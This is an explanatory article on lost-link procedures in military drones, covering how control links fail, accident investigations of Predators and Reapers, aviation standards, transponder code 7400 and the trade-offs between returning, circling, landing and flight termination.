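# Lost-link procedures in military drones and the incidents where they failed

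## Control links and what it means to lose one

Pilots fly military drones, which the US Air Force calls remotely piloted aircraft, by radio or satellite from cockpits on the ground, often on another continent. Contact with the aircraft sometimes breaks in flight, which military crews call "lost link". Operators therefore store instructions in the aircraft beforehand, known as a lost-link procedure, and the autopilot follows them until contact returns or the flight ends. The fullest public record of these procedures concerns the MQ-1 Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018, and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, both made by the American manufacturer General Atomics.

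### Two radio paths and two crews

A Reaper's two crew members sit in a ground control station, where the pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission while the sensor operator works the cameras and weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) describes two links between the station and the aircraft. Near the runway, the station uses line-of-sight radio, exchanging signals directly with the aircraft through an airfield antenna called the ground data terminal. Hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the earth block this path, so the crew uses a satellite link for the rest of the flight.

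The satellite link reaches much further but is slower. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and the pilot sees the effect of a command only after a second such trip. This half-second delay matters little at 13,000 feet but a good deal just above a runway, which is one reason the Air Force divides each flight between two kinds of crew. A launch and recovery element near the runway handles takeoff and landing over the line-of-sight radio. A mission control element, usually in the United States, flies the aircraft in between.

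The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into the disappearance of a Predator over Afghanistan in July 2011 records the timetable of one such flight. The local crew took off at 00:57 Greenwich time and seven minutes later handed the aircraft to a mission crew on the satellite link. Crews arrange these handovers by telephone or text chat. The flight was planned to last 22 hours. The link failed after about 19 hours, when the flight was on its fifth crew.

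Before landing, the mission crew hands control back to the landing crew. At Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023, a Reaper's mission crew did this 16 minutes before touchdown, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The link can therefore fail on either radio path, and it can fail when a crew has just arrived. U.S. Air Force investigators found that in September 2017 a Predator crew lost all contact within a minute of sitting down.

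### Command link and return link

Each radio path carries two streams of data. The command link, or uplink, takes the crew's control inputs to the aircraft. The return link, or downlink, brings back video, position and instrument readings. Lost link means that the operator can no longer command the aircraft, can no longer receive its data, or both.

U.S. Air Force boards often use "lost link" more narrowly. The *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator that crashed in August 2017, for example, equates it with losing the ability to both monitor and control the aircraft. That usage leaves out cases where only one stream fails, some of which have ended in a crash.

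If only the command link fails, the crew can still see what the aircraft is doing but cannot control it. At Kanoya, the crew heard a loud beep and saw a red warning, and the picture switched from the daylight camera to the infrared one. Because the return link still worked, they could tell that the aircraft was climbing away from the runway, although neither of them had commanded it to.

If only the return link fails, the crew can still send commands but cannot see what the aircraft is doing. In July 2011 the Predator crew's main flight display froze, and warnings of missing data appeared on the screens below it. A crew cannot tell from a frozen display whether its commands still reach the aircraft. If they do, the aircraft keeps responding to whatever the controls are set to.

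The U.S. Air Force lost a Predator on 8 March 2016, and its *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes how. The pilot's console locked up at 14:54 Greenwich time, and both links dropped at the same moment. About twelve minutes later, the crew moved control to the second console. Both links came back for five to seven seconds, long enough for the display to show the Predator heading south on its emergency mission, the route stored for a lost link. Then the satellite station briefly muted the signal. When the signal resumed, commands reached the aircraft again but no data came back.

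The Predator had turned north-west again, onto the heading still set at the console. The crew, who the board said had "commanded in the blind", assumed that the whole link was still down and that the aircraft was flying home. The lever that now served as the throttle had until then controlled the sensor operator's camera zoom, and it was at idle. With the engine idling, the autopilot could hold its set airspeed only by descending. Radar lost the aircraft at 15:14, and it probably hit the ground about seven minutes later.

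A return link can also fail gradually. In February 2016, a launch and recovery crew was bringing another Predator down while its video and instrument readings deteriorated. The crew kept sending commands based on what it could see. The aircraft responded, rolled left and entered an unrecoverable spin. According to the U.S. Air Force, it never began its emergency mission.

When a control link fails in only one direction, the standard remedy is to shut off the other direction too. The Predator checklist for a lost satellite link had the crew switch off the command link, which forces the aircraft onto its emergency mission. In March 2016 the crew tried this and failed because the step required the console that had locked up. The checklist for a locked console did not include muting the signal before changing over.

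### Failures that resemble lost link

An Air Force spokesman told Inside Defense, a trade publication, that a lost link does not necessarily mean loss of control, because the aircraft has a programmed path to fly. That holds as long as everything other than the radio still works. Three other failures can accompany a lost link, cause it, or be mistaken for it.

An aircraft can lose satellite navigation without losing its control link, because the GPS signals it uses to find its position arrive separately from the crew's commands. *First, Do No Harm* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes a small Miami-Dade police drone that lost GPS over the Everglades in 2011 and began to drift with the wind. The pilot still had a working command link and used it to shut down the engine. The Predator that disappeared in July 2011 had reported a fault in one of its navigation units about 13 hours before the link failed,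 but it switched to a backup GPS receiver and flew on under normal control.

Loss of electrical power is more serious because the radio, autopilot and navigation equipment all depend on it, but it doesn't always cut the link immediately. The U.S. Air Force found that when one Reaper's generator failed, the crew programmed a route towards an emergency landing crew, then deliberately switched off the satellite link to save the battery. By the time the landing crew made contact, the voltage was too low for a safe landing, and supervisors ordered them to ditch the aircraft in the mountains. A total loss of power also shuts off the transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Most large models carry no backup battery for it because of the weight, according to The Washington Post's *War zones*, a 2014 investigation of military drone crashes.

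Finally, the aircraft itself may fail, with or without the link. In 2025 a Reaper's engine stopped on the way back from a 19-hour mission. The U.S. Air Force describes two automatic and two manual attempts to restart it. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the crew had control throughout and glided the aircraft for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing. The crew of the August 2017 Predator did lose the link, and was still working through the problem with maintenance staff when radar controllers told them that the aircraft had crashed. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to the primary control module, a central part of the flight controls, so the aircraft's failure most likely caused the lost link. From the ground control station, crews can be unable to tell whether only the radio has failed or the aircraft is already falling.

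### Why links fail

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), divides the causes of lost link into environmental and technological. In the accident records, the two often occur together.

Some losses result from the drone's position or movement. Terrain can block the line-of-sight radio link. The satellite link requires an antenna that stays pointed at the satellite, so a drone can break the link by banking too sharply or descending too quickly.

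Links can also fail because of faults on the ground. On 21 July 2008, a ground control station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan, and every screen went black. The Washington Post reports that when power returned some minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed and the third had disappeared. The missing return link of March 2016 was probably also due to a ground fault, as General Atomics concluded that the second console held the wrong encryption keys.

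Onboard equipment can also fail. For the July 2011 Predator, General Atomics listed several faults that could each have cut the link, including the failure of one circuit board in the control module or of the wires that powered it. Some faults are never explained. A small drone at Middle Tennessee State University lost its link four times in one day in 2012, even though an hour-long ground test after the first loss had revealed no problem.

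Weather can also cause a lost link, since heavy rain weakens satellite signals and lightning or ice can damage the aircraft. But in four of the best-documented losses (July 2011, March 2016, August 2017 and September 2017), investigators found no sign that weather played a significant role.

Interference can also disrupt a control link, and much of it comes from friendly forces. Air Combat Command found that in one landing accident, a drone rolling down the runway received two command signals at once because another unit was improperly using an uplink frequency after a new allocation plan had gone out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* describes a takeoff accident in which the crew had stayed on the default start-up frequency, its ground transmitter was badly degraded, and two other terminals were using the same or similar frequencies. Jamming is deliberate interference that adds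 noise until the receiver cannot use the signal. GAO warned in 2012 that unmanned aircraft relied on unprotected radio frequencies, which left them vulnerable to both accidental interference and jamming.

### What the aircraft does next

The aircraft cannot tell its operators which of these causes is at work, and the response has to be in place before the cause is known. Planners choose among five default behaviours, meaning what the aircraft does if the link fails and no new command arrives:

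- **Return:** the aircraft flies a stored route back to a base or to a point where a local crew can pick it up.
- **Loiter:** it circles at a set place and height while waiting for the link.
- **Continue:** it carries on with the mission it was flying.
- **Land:** it comes down by itself, at an airfield or another chosen spot.
- **Flight termination:** it ends the flight deliberately, for example by cutting the engine, forcing a dive or firing a charge.

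A procedure may combine several of these. A common sequence is to circle for a set time and then head for the launch site.

### How often links fail

The best-known count of drone crashes comes from the same Washington Post investigation, for which Craig Whitlock obtained more than 50,000 pages of military records. The records document 418 major accidents involving large US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A, the most severe category, which covers a destroyed aircraft or at least $2 million in damage. Links were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, or at least 49 aircraft if "worst" means Class A.

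Elsewhere the article states more carefully that the links failed "around the time of the crash", which does not establish that lost links brought down all 49 aircraft. A lost link may have led to some of the crashes, but in others, as in August 2017, one fault probably disabled both the radio and the flight controls. A link may also fail because an aircraft already tumbling out of control has turned its antenna away from the satellite.

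The count also leaves out every flight on which the link dropped and came back, evidently a large number, so it can't show how often a lost link ends in a crash. Most outages last a few seconds and do no harm, and several pilots told investigators that they seldom worried until one had lasted more than a few minutes. The board on the March 2016 crash considered the loss of a return link too common to count as a significant factor in its own right. With outages that frequent, some will happen close to the time of a crash by coincidence.

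*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) cites Air Force Safety Center data showing 87 Class A accidents with unmanned aircraft in a decade, including nine in 2023 and seven in 2024, but these totals do not separate out those involving lost links. Enemy fire has meanwhile become a larger cause of losses. Of at least 35 Reapers the United States has lost over the last few years, Task & Purpose attributes at least 16 to the war with Iran and seven to Houthi fire from Yemen.

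The US armed services do not appear to publish a rate of link loss per flight or per hour. The closest official figures are civilian ones from the Federal Aviation Administration, reproduced by Rosenkrans, for drones that universities, police forces and government agencies flew between October 2009 and September 2014. In total, they show 72 lost-link events in 18,645 flights and about 8,450 flight hours, or one event every 117 hours. At that rate, a Predator on 22-hour sorties would lose its link roughly once every five flights. Testimony from Predator pilots suggests the real rate was higher, although the civilian operators, many of whom flew small drones within sight, may not have reported interruptions of a few seconds.

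## How the aircraft detects the loss and follows its stored plan

Most interruptions to the control signal end within seconds, so designers use a timer to delay the aircraft's response. The delay must be long enough that the aircraft doesn't abandon its mission over brief interruptions, but short enough that it doesn't fly on for too long with nobody in control. When the timer runs out, the autopilot switches to the stored plan: a first turn or climb, a route along waypoints, a holding point where the aircraft circles, and some way of ending the flight if contact never returns.

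### Declaring the link lost

The most precise public definitions of this step come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international civil flights. A draft Fijian standard, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), reproduces them. If the link drops out, becomes too slow or starts corrupting data, the system enters a "decision state", which can last no longer than the "lost C2 link decision time" (C2 stands for command and control). If the link recovers within that time, the event counts as an interruption and the pilot carries on; otherwise, the system enters the lost-link state.

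ICAO requires the wait to suit the airspace but doesn't specify a number of seconds. Presumably the wait should be shorter in crowded skies than over open ocean. *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a set of instructions for the RQ-7B Shadow, a small American reconnaissance drone, gives a timeout of 15 seconds. An aircraft flying at 150 knots covers about 0.6 nautical miles in that time. With a five-minute timeout, it would cover 12.5 nautical miles.

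The actual delay can be longer than the timer setting. ASTM's *F3002-22*, an industry standard for small drones, measures the timeout from the moment the system has confirmed the loss, so the time spent confirming it adds to the delay.

The aircraft can check only the signals it receives, so it may not notice if only the return link to the pilot fails. ICAO's rules cover this case by letting either the system or the pilot declare the link lost. ICAO also acknowledges that a pilot may sometimes need to shut down a link in flight to make the flight safer.

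The Predator checklist relied on such a shutdown to start the emergency mission. According to the U.S. Air Force, the crew ran the checklist in July 2011 when the return link failed.

Under the ICAO text, monitoring equipment at both ends of the link must alert the pilot when transmission or reception stops, when too little data gets through for safe control, and when the monitor itself fails. Operators must also log every interruption that starts the timer, including those that end before it runs out, with the aircraft's position and, where practicable, the probable cause. The US armed services have published no comparable record.

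### The stored route

On a Predator, the mission pilot enters the emergency mission, according to the U.S. Air Force report on the aircraft that disappeared in September 2017. The pilot at the controls when the link fails may therefore be relying on a route that a colleague entered hours earlier. According to the same report, the aircraft should have flown its preset mission once the satellite link failed. The emergency mission stored in a Predator in July 2011 would have taken it back to its launch base.

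The Shadow's lost-link plan is much simpler. Operators load it through mission-planning software before launch. After the 15 seconds, the aircraft flies straight to a single stored position, the "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point". It flies there at 2,000 feet above the ground, or at its assigned height if that is lower, and stays above 500 feet and inside its reserved airspace.

Those heights match the limits of the Shadow's parachute, which will not deploy below 500 feet or above 2,000, so the parachute can bring the aircraft down at any point in the trip. Another aircraft's plan might begin with a climb, because extra height can restore a blocked line-of-sight signal. Close to a runway, the first manoeuvre may be an automatic go-around.

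A drone far from base needs a series of waypoints, each with a position and a height, to clear mountains and avoid closed airspace on the way. Planners set the waypoints, and the autopilot follows them using the aircraft's own navigation equipment.

A drone may also leave its stored route temporarily if it carries a detect-and-avoid system, which steers it away from other aircraft. Diotalevi (2026) reports in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that this system stays active after the link fails, so a drone may manoeuvre away from a fighter sent to inspect it. (IFATCA is the international federation of air traffic controllers.) Existing interception rules also rely heavily on visual signals between pilots, which don't work when the drone's pilot is on the ground and has lost contact with it. ICAO's drone panel has proposed warning intercepting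 crews about the automatic manoeuvres and adding "lost C2 link" to the standard vocabulary for interceptions.

### What the crew does in the meantime

The crew has two tasks while the aircraft flies its plan: regaining the link and finding the aircraft. The July 2011 report gives the times of the main steps, all in Greenwich time:

- **19:53:** the return link failed, and the crew started the checklist.
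- **19:56:** the crew asked air traffic control to look for the aircraft on radar.
- **20:05:** the crew contacted the launch and recovery element and arranged for it to try its own radio.
- **23:04:** the operations centre reported that the aircraft had crashed, based on when its fuel should have run out.

The call at 20:05 offered a second way to regain control. The Predator had been circling only about 20 nautical miles from the landing crew, whose radio might still have worked if the fault lay in the satellite, the distant ground station or the aircraft's satellite equipment.

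In September 2017, the crew reported the lost link to the controlling agencies, then worked through its checklists with maintenance staff. The crew and the operations supervisor also asked radar sites and a nearby fighter to search around the last known position and along the emergency mission route. Neither the 2011 search nor the 2017 search found the aircraft. But the stored route had a second use in 2017, because it gave searchers a path to check as well as a last known position.

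If a Shadow flies away out of control, its crew must pass on its last known position, height, direction and remaining flying time. A controller can use these to work out how far the aircraft could get. Without a reliable route, the search area grows every minute until the fuel runs out.

### Transponder codes 7400 and 7600

Air traffic controllers may learn of a lost link from their own screens before the crew calls. An aircraft's transponder answers radar signals with a four-digit code. *SERA.13005 SSR transponder Mode A code setting*, a rule from Britain's civil aviation regulator, the UK CAA, reserves 7700 for an emergency, 7600 for radio-communication failure and 7500 for unlawful interference such as a hijacking. The CAA's *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction* for controllers adds 7400 for an unmanned aircraft that has lost its control link.

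Code 7600 means that the pilot is flying the aircraft but cannot talk to controllers. Code 7400 means that the pilot has lost control of the aircraft, though he or she can often still talk to controllers, for instance by telephone. The Shadow's instructions send the aircraft to the same holding point in both cases. When voice communications fail, the operator steers the drone there, waits, and lands it if they cannot be restored, but when the control link fails, the autopilot has to fly the aircraft.

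Before code 7400 existed, crews who lost their link had to choose between codes meant for other problems. The Global Airspace Integration Team, a group of specialists in drone regulation, described the difficulty before 2012 in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft into Non-Segregated Airspace*. A drone that is following its plan correctly may be in no immediate danger, so 7700 overstates the danger. Code 7600 suggests that nobody can reach the pilot, who may be the controller's best source of information. The group favoured a new code but said it had found no experiment measuring the benefit, and it recommended simulations.

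The United States introduced transponder code 7400 for lost links in November 2016. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's notice to controllers, *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), some transponders switched to 7400 automatically, but others still sent 7600, and controllers had to handle those as lost links too. A drone sending 7600 could therefore have lost either its radio or its control link.

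The current controllers' manual says only that drones "may" transmit 7400, so the absence of that code does not prove the link is working. When the code appears, the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* tells the controller to look up the lost-link procedure in the aircraft's special airworthiness certificate or its FAA authorisation. The controller then coordinates with others to let the drone carry out the procedure, and tells a supervisor so there is a record. If the drone departs from the procedure, the manual's emergency provisions apply.

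The code identifies the kind of failure but not the aircraft's route, height or holding time, so it is most useful when the controller already knows the plan.

Adoption elsewhere has been slow. ICAO's drone panel had agreed on 7400 by 2020, according to *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), a paper from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. ICAO had still not made the code a worldwide standard when Britain adopted it for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, according to *Squawk 7400*, an article by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. Diotalevi reports that the panel approved its last package of proposals in March 2026 and that they then needed review by ICAO's Air Navigation Commission.

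### Holding and the end of the flight

The aircraft loiters at the holding point. A Shadow loiters for up to an hour. If the link has not returned by then, its flight termination system stops the engine so that the propeller cannot damage the parachute. It then opens the parachute to recover the aircraft with as little damage as possible.

The Shadow waits and comes down at the same place, so its planners should choose one where the ground is empty and the aircraft can pick up a signal from its control station while it circles. Reception may be best near the station, but there are also people there.

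If no crew makes contact with a returning Predator and its stored plan doesn't specify another way to end the flight, the aircraft circles until it runs out of fuel. The operations centre in 2011 therefore used the estimated time of fuel exhaustion to decide when the flight was over.

If the signal returns, the aircraft may continue its stored plan for a time. Under the ICAO text, the system must notify both the pilot and the aircraft that the link is back, but the pilot must take a deliberate action before normal control resumes. This leaves time to check the console. That precaution was missing in March 2016, when a Predator took up an old heading as soon as commands reached it again.

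### A worked example of fuel and holding time

Fuel limits how long an aircraft can wait before it must land. The time available for holding is:

holding time = fuel endurance − reserve − (distance ÷ ground speed)

Suppose a drone loses its link 300 nautical miles from base. It flies at 150 knots, has fuel for 6 hours and must land with 1 hour in reserve. The flight home takes 2 hours, which leaves 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 hours for holding.

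A 30-knot headwind on the way home would reduce the drone's ground speed to 120 knots, even though its airspeed would still be 150 knots. The return would then take 2.5 hours, and the time for holding would fall to 2.5 hours. Both calculations assume that the drone burns fuel at the same rate whether circling or cruising.

A wrong wind forecast is more dangerous if the drone waits far from base before flying home. If it circles for 2.5 hours at the far end and then meets a 60-knot headwind, the trip home takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the drone arrives with 10 minutes of fuel. If it flies home first, the same wind only shortens the wait at base, where the landing crew can also try to contact it with their own radio.

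### Why the plan needs updating

A plan that is correct when the pilot enters it can be wrong by the time the aircraft needs it. Suppose the pilot in the still-air example stores the instruction "hold for 3 hours, then return", and the drone stays on station with its link working. If the link fails one hour after the plan is stored, 5 hours of fuel remain, and the drone reaches base with empty tanks. If it fails two hours after, the drone runs out of fuel 150 nautical miles short.

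Tying the end of the hold to the remaining fuel would prevent that mistake, but the route can also go out of date. The first leg may be safe if the drone starts it from one valley but run into a ridge if it starts from the next. A drone that flew around a neighbouring country on the way out may cross that country's border if the plan sends it straight home. Storms can move onto the return route, icing can develop at the planned height, and the destination runway can close.

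The Shadow's instructions avoid most of this by keeping the aircraft in one block of airspace, where a single point loaded before launch can serve for the whole flight. But when a Predator spends 20 hours moving between targets, its pilot has to revise the emergency mission as the aircraft moves and conditions change, and each new crew needs to check the plan the last one left. Each revision also has to reach the aircraft before the link fails, because after that the aircraft can only follow the plan it already has.

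Revising the plan can mislead air traffic controllers. An American controller who sees code 7400 consults a procedure approved before the flight. If the crew has since stored a different route without telling anyone, the controller may clear the wrong airspace. GAIT wanted standard lost-link manoeuvres so that controllers would know what to expect. A revised plan is more likely than a fixed manoeuvre to suit the aircraft's fuel, position and weather, but it is harder for everyone else to predict. Crews can keep some flexibility and some predictability by changing the route within agreed limits and reporting each change.

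### What flight-safety rules require

ICAO's rules focus on the link and the moment it is lost. Besides the timer and the alerts, the text that Fiji reproduces requires equipment that detects a lost link, and it requires the area where the link works properly to suit the planned flight, including contingency operations. In practice, planners should choose a lost-link route along which the aircraft has a chance of regaining contact. The text's stated start date is 26 November 2026.

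A companion standard covers how operators run international drone flights. ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gave it the same starting date, but Diotalevi reports that the Air Navigation Commission has recommended delaying it until November 2030.

The FAA's manual describes the lost-link procedure as one that operators program into the flight management system and associate with the flight plan. It does not prescribe a single manoeuvre for every drone, so it refers controllers to the documents for each aircraft. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, has tried to make civil practice more uniform. Its *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023) covers nearly all classes of airspace and every phase of flight, including taxiing, but does not cover helicopters or recreational drones. According to Unmanned Airspace's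 trade news report *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the guidance becomes official only if the FAA formally considers it.

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority notes in *Certified Category UAS* that ICAO's civil rules do not apply to state aircraft, such as military drones. However, it adds that a military drone that navigates less well than civil traffic may have to accept restrictions and longer routes.

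The main shared military text is NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), known as STANAG 4671, which covers the design of fixed-wing drones. Its first edition, from 2009, already required the manufacturer to establish a strategy for losing the link, obtain approval for it and describe it in the flight manual. The aircraft had to try to reconnect by itself, and the crew had to receive a distinct visual and audible warning of a total loss. The accompanying guidance recommended storing the flight path on board and letting the aircraft reconnect to any available control station. It also recommended that the original station predict and display the aircraft's position after the loss, based on the mission plan, the progress made before the loss and the stored strategy.

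The 2009 edition also required a means of emergency recovery, which could be a system for ending the flight, a recovery procedure, or both. The guidance gave three acceptable procedures: flying to a site where nobody was likely to be killed, flying towards home to regain the link, or orbiting a stored waypoint. The designers' choice had to work throughout the aircraft's range of speeds and heights, in the worst combination of conditions, and they had to guard it against accidental activation. Any electrical power it needed had to come from the most reliable supply on board, with an automatic switch to the battery if the main generating system failed.

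One especially strict requirement was that no single failure in the design of the control link could lead to a "hazardous" event, a category that included a forced landing likely to destroy the aircraft even if nobody was hurt. A designer who relied on the stored plan to meet that requirement would have to show that the fault that disabled the radio could not also disable the plan. In the July 2011 Predator, by contrast, one suspected cause of the lost link was a circuit board in the same module that ran the flight controls.

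NATO replaced the standard in 2017 and again in 2019. DASA accepts the latest version, Edition 3, only with additions. It noted in about 2021 that designers and military authorities had not yet used Edition 3 enough to give it a proven safety record. Edition 3 does not cover flight that the crew cannot predict, so it suits a lost-link plan with a fixed route better than one that lets the aircraft choose its own. It also does not cover how to secure the control link against deliberate interference, which DASA leaves to the organisations that design or buy the drone.

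## Choosing between returning, circling, landing and self-destruction

NATO's design standard requires a strategy for losing the link but lets the designer choose it, and the best choice depends on why the link failed. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), written for US military test ranges, lists eight causes of an unplanned lost link. Radio interference could include jamming, but none of the other causes is an attack. That is reasonable for a test range, but over hostile territory planners also have to allow for an enemy who wants to bring down or capture the aircraft. A default that works well after an accidental failure may be a bad choice in that situation.

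### Returning to base

Returning depends on working navigation and flight controls, a safe route and a safe base. It protects the aircraft and any secret equipment on board, and brings the aircraft within radio range of the landing crew. If the link was lost for a harmless reason, such as a fault at a distant ground station, the operators lose only the rest of the mission.

Most of the risk in returning comes from the route. The Range Commanders Council lists a planning error in the "fly home" mode as one cause of "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. An enemy that can track the aircraft can also follow it towards its base, and one that can jam the link can decide when it sets off. Planners can end the route at a pick-up point away from the base, or add turns to disguise the destination, but the extra distance uses fuel.

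### Circling

Circling makes sense if the outage will be short or someone on the ground can fix it, and most outages last only seconds. The aircraft stays close to its task, searchers know where to look, and the crew has time to change consoles or call the landing crew.

Circling doesn't help when the cause of the lost link depends on where the aircraft is. If a ridge blocks the signal, the aircraft may stay behind the ridge, and if a jammer covers the area, it stays within the jammer's range. Circling also burns fuel without bringing the aircraft closer to home. A drone circling for three hours at 110 knots flies 330 nautical miles over the same patch of ground, where gunners can predict its path and the same people live under it the whole time. Planners can limit how long the aircraft circles and set another default action to follow, as the Shadow's planners do when they bring it down after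 an hour.

### Landing or ditching

Landing is the right choice if contact won't return soon enough and flying on is more dangerous than coming down. The cause of the lost link matters less here, as long as the autopilot still works. The main benefit of landing is that it puts a smaller area at risk. A drone with six hours of fuel and a speed of 150 knots could come down anywhere within 900 nautical miles. If it descends at once to a chosen field or stretch of sea, it endangers only people near that spot and along the way down.

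A large fixed-wing drone needs a runway and automatic landing equipment. Without them, it can only crash in a chosen place. If it comes down gently, it may also survive intact enough to be worth taking. White reports that US forces destroyed the Reaper that made a forced landing in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Coalition aircraft destroy US drone that crashed in Syria* reports that coalition aircraft destroyed another Reaper after it crashed, most likely because its pilots had lost control of it. Friendly forces could reach the aircraft in both cases, but if they can't, whoever finds it first can keep it.

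### Flight termination

Flight termination is based on the assumption that an uncontrolled aircraft is worse than a destroyed one, because it might hit somebody or an enemy might capture it. The operator loses the aircraft every time, even if the link would have come back a minute later. Termination also doesn't guarantee secrecy, since parts of the wreck may survive.

Test ranges use self-destruction mainly to protect people. According to the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008), ranges typically put a stray aircraft into a "zero-lift, zero-thrust condition" by some destructive mechanism. Range staff send the command by line-of-sight radio, which still works when the pilot's control link fails if the two are independent. Some termination systems are also "fail safe", which the council's 2001 glossary defines as activating when the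 system loses power, its radio signal or a tone carried on that signal.

Ranges can accept such a harsh rule because they keep the ground below empty and because many of the aircraft are unproven. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) covers experimental aircraft but not those certified as airworthy. It tells ranges to check that the "fly home" software would keep the aircraft inside its assigned airspace, and to add an independent termination system if necessary. If a range can't confine a flight to unpopulated areas, the limit is less than one expected casualty (a death or serious injury) per million flight hours. An aircraft that crashes once every 10,000 hours would meet that limit only if it averaged less than one casualty per 100 crashes.

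A termination system can also destroy a healthy aircraft. On 29 March 1999, the US Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance drone, during a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. A team more than 100 miles away, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, was testing the termination transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month, and the aircraft picked up the signal. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the drone shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a "death spiral". NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) confirms that the aircraft had been working normally until then.

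According to Flight International, the two bases interfered with each other because they were in separate training areas, and the rules required units to coordinate frequencies only within one area. The Global Hawk's high altitude also made signals from different areas more likely to overlap. The programme later changed its approach to flight termination to prevent a repeat.

### Why operational drones seldom carry a termination system

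Self-destruct commands are limited mostly by distance, because a line-of-sight transmitter cannot reach a drone far beyond the horizon. The Range Commanders Council also says that termination systems are vulnerable to interference and unauthorised users. An enemy who learned how to send the command could destroy the aircraft.

The council's engineers examined more than 60 systems in search of a long-range alternative and built a prototype around the Iridium satellite network. They successfully sent commands from California to a drone flying over Maryland. But over 103 hours of testing, the link was available only 96.6% of the time, short of the required 99.9%, and commands could take up to four seconds to arrive. The prototype could also order a drone to return to base or fly a set pattern, which the council thought might remove the need for a traditional termination system on aircraft that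 had already proved reliable.

A drone could instead destroy itself automatically when its link failed, but links fail often. At the FAA's civilian rate of one lost link every 117 flight hours, such a drone would last an average of less than five days in the air.

*System Considerations*, from a US Navy training manual, reflects these priorities. It requires automatic recovery after a lost link "in all cases", but says only that a drone without redundant systems "may" need an independent termination system with manual activation.

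Some operational drones do carry one, such as the Shadow with its parachute. A Predator over Iraq in November 2007 had a more destructive kind and, like the Global Hawk, was lost without anyone deciding to destroy it. According to The Nation's *The ‘Crash and Burn’ Future of Drone Warfare*, an electronic failure set off the Predator's self-destruct mechanism and it crashed.

### How the choice affects air traffic controllers

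In shared airspace, a drone's default lost-link response also affects other aircraft, because controllers have to move them out of its way. Fern, Rorie and Shively (2014), in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested this in a NASA simulation of busy Southern California airspace. The 12 retired controllers who took part had all worked that airspace and averaged 25 years' experience in approach control. One drone modelled on the Predator crossed the sector while they brought airliners down towards Los Angeles.

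Each controller worked ten runs of 17 minutes, two for each of five conditions:

- **No emergency:** the drone flew its planned route.
- **Early return:** it lost its link and turned back after one minute.
- **Late return:** it lost its link and turned back after eight minutes.
- **Continue:** it lost its link, stayed on its planned route and went back to its mission height of 14,000 feet after one minute.
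- **Emergency landing:** its oil pressure dropped and it immediately descended about 10,000 feet to an air base inside the sector.

The researchers found no significant differences between the procedures in safety, efficiency or workload, although they had expected sudden turns and descents to do the most harm. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed (3 nautical miles sideways and 1,000 feet vertically) an average of 0.60 times per run. The average was lowest for the emergency landing, at 0.46, and highest for the early return, at 0.83. Controllers took an average of 57.5 to 62.7 seconds to accept an aircraft from a neighbouring sector. The average distance that other aircraft flew through the sector varied by less than a quarter of a nautical mile.

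Even so, the controllers ranked "continue" first, then the late return, the early return and the emergency landing, and the order was the same for safety, efficiency and workload. They preferred small changes and plenty of warning.

Twelve controllers are too few to rule out a real effect, especially since the early return produced nearly twice as many separation failures as the emergency landing. The controllers were unusually experienced, and the FAA had already agreed to most of the procedures, which were designed to cause little disruption. Fern and colleagues point out that they never ran the sector without a drone, so even the "no emergency" runs may have added work. They also didn't test a drone that started circling immediately, which they give as an example of a deliberately disruptive case that would have shown whether their measurements could detect disruption. The study offers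 some support for delaying a turn, mostly from the controllers' preferences, but no evidence about circling.

### Attempts to standardise the procedures

GAIT had called for standard lost-link manoeuvres. In 2012, four master's students at George Mason University in Virginia developed a way to compare lost-link procedures. They did the work for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Their proposal, *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012), left the wider drone community to choose the best procedure. It also assumed that everything on the aircraft except the control link still worked.

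Their final presentation, *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, describes two models. The first estimated whether a controller would notice the drone's transponder signal before the drone's first manoeuvre, which the sample procedure set at about three minutes. The students fitted a curve to reaction times from an earlier MITRE experiment and ran 200,000 trials. Controllers took an average of 57 seconds to notice, and in 2.5% of trials they noticed only after the manoeuvre had begun. The same curve implies that if the drone turned after one minute, about 37% of controllers would not yet have noticed, unless the pilot had called them. This may partly explain why controllers in the NASA study preferred the late return.

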